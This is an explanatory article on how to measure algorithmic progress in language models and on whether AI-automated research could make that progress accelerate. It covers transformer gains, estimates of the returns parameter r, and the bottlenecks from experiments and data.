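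Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, is harder to classify. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the capabilities of a larger model, BERT, with 3 percent of the training computation. That looks like a 33-fold gain, but someone had to train BERT first. Distillation is clearly an insight, though it wouldn't have reduced the computation needed to train the first BERT.

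Agreement between estimates can also be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three sources that imply halving times of 6, 7½ and 8 months. Two are for the computation needed to train a model. The third is for the cost of running one, and the post attributes that fall mostly to distillation.

### A few large ideas or many small ones

Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular ideas. They removed individual improvements from a small transformer, such as its method of normalisation or its way of marking word order, and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most of the improvements saved less than half of the computation. Together with the switch from LSTM to the transformer, they gave a 7.9-fold gain, although multiplying the separate gains would have given a 21.7-fold gain.

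That left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained, so Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation. It was 7.9-fold at an easy performance target and 29-fold at a harder one, and they put it at about 77-fold for the amount of computation typical of notable models in 2017. Extending the trend to 2023 gave this breakdown:

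| Change | Computation saved at 2023 scale | Doublings of efficiency | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold | 8.5 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold | 1.9 | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6-fold | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 11.7 | 100% |

The second row comes from a 2022 finding, known as Chinchilla scaling, that developers should increase a model's size and its training data in equal proportion. An influential 2020 paper had recommended putting more of any extra computation into size. Nobody knows how many developers followed the 2020 advice, so the saving is uncertain.

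The first row is even more uncertain. The LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ calculations each, so estimating the transformer's advantage at 2023 scale requires extrapolating more than 100,000-fold. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers, and similar work on LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. But when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two trends by 25 percent in either direction, the two largest changes still made up most of the doublings.

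Their total is also 6.5 times smaller than the 2024 estimate of a 22,000-fold gain. Even if many small ideas account for the whole difference, the two large changes still make up 72 percent of the doublings in the 22,000-fold gain. This supports the case for a few large ideas over Genewein and colleagues' view that many incremental changes produced most of the improvement.

If that is right, weighting every insight equally works badly. Suppose a list contains the transformer, Chinchilla scaling and eight minor changes that together produced everything in the third row. Removing the eight would cut the count by 80 percent but the doublings by only 12 percent. The slope of the count would therefore depend mostly on how many minor changes the compiler included.

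Weighting all insights equally would also make forecasts less reliable if a few large ideas produce most of the gain. Two ideas as large as the transformer would be more than enough for a 1,000-fold gain in efficiency, but a steady count of minor insights is almost no help in predicting when such ideas will arrive. If each insight improved efficiency 1.5-fold, the same gain would take 17 insights, and their total effect would be fairly predictable because lucky and unlucky years would average out. Equal weighting therefore does little harm if most of the gain comes from small ideas, as long as their typical size stays the same.

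However, efficiency isn't a complete measure of importance. Some normalisation methods save little computation but keep training stable. FlashAttention speeds up the transformer's attention step without reducing the number of calculations. Patel and Han argue that the main value of many improvements was to make very large training runs possible.

Reasoning models are also hard to compare on this measure because they take much more computation to run. One estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite puts the benefit of these models at about a tenfold increase in training computation, or 3.3 doublings, which is more than the gain from Chinchilla scaling.

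### Whether the transformer was a jump

*Algorithmic progress in language models* found no clear slowdown in efficiency gains after the transformer appeared in 2017. If that one idea had supplied most of the progress, efficiency might have jumped when it appeared and then improved more slowly. The paper put the transformer's advantage at sevenfold, or about 20 percent of all the doublings in efficiency over nine years. That is worth nearly two years of ordinary progress, which is large for one idea but easy to miss in scattered data. Gundlach and colleagues quote the same paper's figure as 60-fold, which would make the share about 41 percent.

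An advantage that grows with scale can reconcile a very important idea with a smooth trend. The numbers below are invented.

| Level of performance | Computation an LSTM needs | Computation a transformer needs | Transformer's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 5 | 2-fold |
| Good | 1,000 | 100 | 10-fold |
| Excellent | 100,000 | 2,000 | 50-fold |

Suppose developers use 20 times as much computation every three years, moving down one row each time, and nobody has a new idea after the transformer. Efficiency measured against the LSTM still rises fivefold every three years.

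In a similar example with realistic numbers, Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of transformers that differ only in how much computation developers use for them. All use a mixture of experts, which runs only part of the network for each word. If that amount of computation grows at its historical pace, the transformers' efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by 63 percent a year, but they stay twice as efficient as a transformer that runs the whole network for each word.

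A smooth rise in efficiency is weak evidence of a steady flow of insights, because it could come from one idea and a growing budget. Recent insights are also harder to recognize, because an idea that will matter enormously at large scale may look modest, or even harmful, in a small experiment. Anyone who judged the transformer only by its results on small models would underrate it.

### Estimating the returns parameter

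Efficiency estimates also let researchers estimate the returns parameter, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Doubling cumulative effort quadruples efficiency if r is 2, but raises it by only 41 percent if r is 0.5.

The simplest estimate of r divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses Stockfish, a free chess program, to show how wrong this can be. The paper converts gains in Stockfish's playing strength into computation saved, counting about 100 rating points as one doubling of efficiency. It measures effort by how many tests of proposed changes the project ran each day. Efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and effort by 23 percent, so the simple estimate of r is 2.4.

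But that shortcut assumes both quantities have grown steadily for long enough to settle into balance. Erdil and colleagues instead fitted Jones's growth equation to 255 measurements of efficiency, allowing for random fluctuations and occasional leaps, such as one in 2020 when Stockfish adopted a small neural network. This lowered the estimate of r to 0.83, though the data can't rule out 1.

For other software, they had only an average rate of progress, and they measured effort by the number of authors publishing on each subject. Linear programming finds the best plan within a set of limits, and SAT solvers look for a way to satisfy many logical conditions at once.

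| Field | Period | Doubling time of efficiency | Central estimate of r | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Image recognition | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |

These estimates are tentative. Each combines a single figure for progress with a starting assumption that r probably lies between 0.03 and 37.5. The high value for SAT solvers rests on a doubling time that Erdil and colleagues inferred from a remark that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware. The reinforcement learning figure measures the reduction in the practice a program needs, rather than in computation.

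Even plentiful data may not settle the matter. Erdil and colleagues also re-examined Bloom and colleagues' figures for the US economy from 1948 to 2014 and got an r of about 0.25. But research effort and productivity had risen together so closely that 66 yearly observations held only about as much information as three for separating the effect of effort from the effect of rising difficulty. At the usual 5 percent level, they couldn't rule out that measured effort had no effect on productivity. It would be hard to believe that it had none, but because the data can't exclude this, the case for ideas getting harder to find depends partly on assuming that research effort matters.

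### Why an r above 1 could mean acceleration

Suppose AI systems do all AI research on a fixed number of computers. When efficiency doubles, the same computers can do twice as much research. Whether progress then speeds up depends on how much more research the next doubling takes.

Research goes twice as fast after each doubling of efficiency. If r is 2, each doubling requires cumulative effort to grow by 41 percent, so it takes 71 percent as long as the last (1.41/2). If r is 0.5, cumulative effort has to quadruple, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last (4/2). In general, the time changes by a factor of 2^(1/r − 1). The table assumes the first doubling takes 12 months.

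| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

If every insight improved efficiency by the same factor, the cumulative count would flatten in the first row, follow a straight line in the second and curve upward in the third. Some physical limit would have to stop the trend in the last row, because that trend fits infinitely many doublings into 41 months.

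The calculation also assumes that savings in training carry over fully to research. Epoch AI notes that running more AI researchers on the same computers requires each one to use less computation when it runs, which is a separate kind of efficiency from needing less computation to train.

Cunningham and colleagues extend the idea to research that AI only partly automates. They multiply r by how much a more capable model raises research effort and by how much an efficiency gain raises capability. If the product exceeds 1, progress accelerates without extra people or computers.

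They set r at about 1 because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate that multiplying training computation by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. With these values, the product reaches 1 when each point raises research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

Their actual figure of 9 percent a point comes from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff more recently reported a fourfold gain, which is about 9 percent a point, compounded over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A METR survey found self-reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, and a twofold gain would give only 4 percent a point.

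The threshold is just as uncertain. If efficiency has grown tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, and effort has grown threefold, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 percent. That is below the 9 percent estimate, so the same model would predict acceleration. But effort may have grown faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

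### Experiments, data and other bottlenecks

The main objection to a rapid acceleration is that testing an idea takes computation as well as thought. Suppose a project needs ten days of thinking and ten days of experiments. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast would finish in 10.1 days instead of 20, which is slightly less than twice as fast. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 10 percent of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments.

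Faster researchers could make up for some of this by choosing experiments more carefully, but nobody has reliable figures for how much that would help. In a 2025 study, Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how easily researchers and computation can replace each other, but the results were inconclusive.

Gundlach and colleagues' results imply another bottleneck. If the best ideas improve efficiency only at larger scale, finding them won't help much unless developers also train larger models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals training computation multiplied by the smaller of efficiency and training computation. With 100 units of computation, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising efficiency further to 1,000 adds nothing.

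They also offer the reply that researchers may have found ideas that suit large scale because they expected more computation every year, and that AI researchers with a fixed supply might look for different ones. Ho takes both sides seriously but expects bottlenecks to be strong. He sees roughly a 15 percent chance of an explosion in which efficiency rises 100,000-fold in a year.

Progress could also come in short spurts if AI improves only some parts of the work. Suppose training has two necessary steps that each use 50 units of computation, and AI reduces the second step's use by a factor of 100. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, and further improvements to the second step can save at most another 0.5 units. Some methods also have a natural limit. For example, if a program already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity, using the chip more fully can at most double its speed.

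Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of training data would slow an acceleration without stopping it. For example, AI might need millions of recorded examples of people at work to learn every job. Patel and Han add some support, because many past improvements in data came from filtering text in different ways and seeing which worked best. Automated researchers could plausibly do that quickly, although the gains from filtering the same text are limited.

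### More work done and more insights found

AI already does a great deal of research work. According to Anthropic figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues, lines of code added per engineer per day at the company rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But lines of code measure output, not insights. If writing code takes 30 percent of a project's time and AI makes it eight times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.36 times as fast. The extra code may also be needlessly long, or support products instead of research.

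A comparison of research decisions comes closer to measuring insight. Anthropic found that its Mythos Preview model made better choices than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for its 2025 models. Choosing the next step in an existing project is valuable, but it is easier than inventing something like the attention mechanism, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product.

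On benchmarks of AI research, models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to improve a program against a clear target, but they often fail at complex debugging. Clear targets suit AI because it can easily check its own progress. Cunningham and colleagues warn that improvements of this kind may run out quickly, and that AI could get better at finding them without getting much better at finding major breakthroughs.

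Faster progress wouldn't settle the question either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models how improvements pass from one generation of AI to the next, and distinguishes rapid progress from progress that amplifies itself. A large increase in spending could produce rapid progress that doesn't amplify itself. Progress could also begin to amplify itself before any acceleration is visible, because early gains may be small.

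A more direct test would record who or what produced each advance. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish what share of technical advances comes from AI and how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI models. Those figures would show whether AI is raising the number of insights per year or mainly helping researchers write more code.
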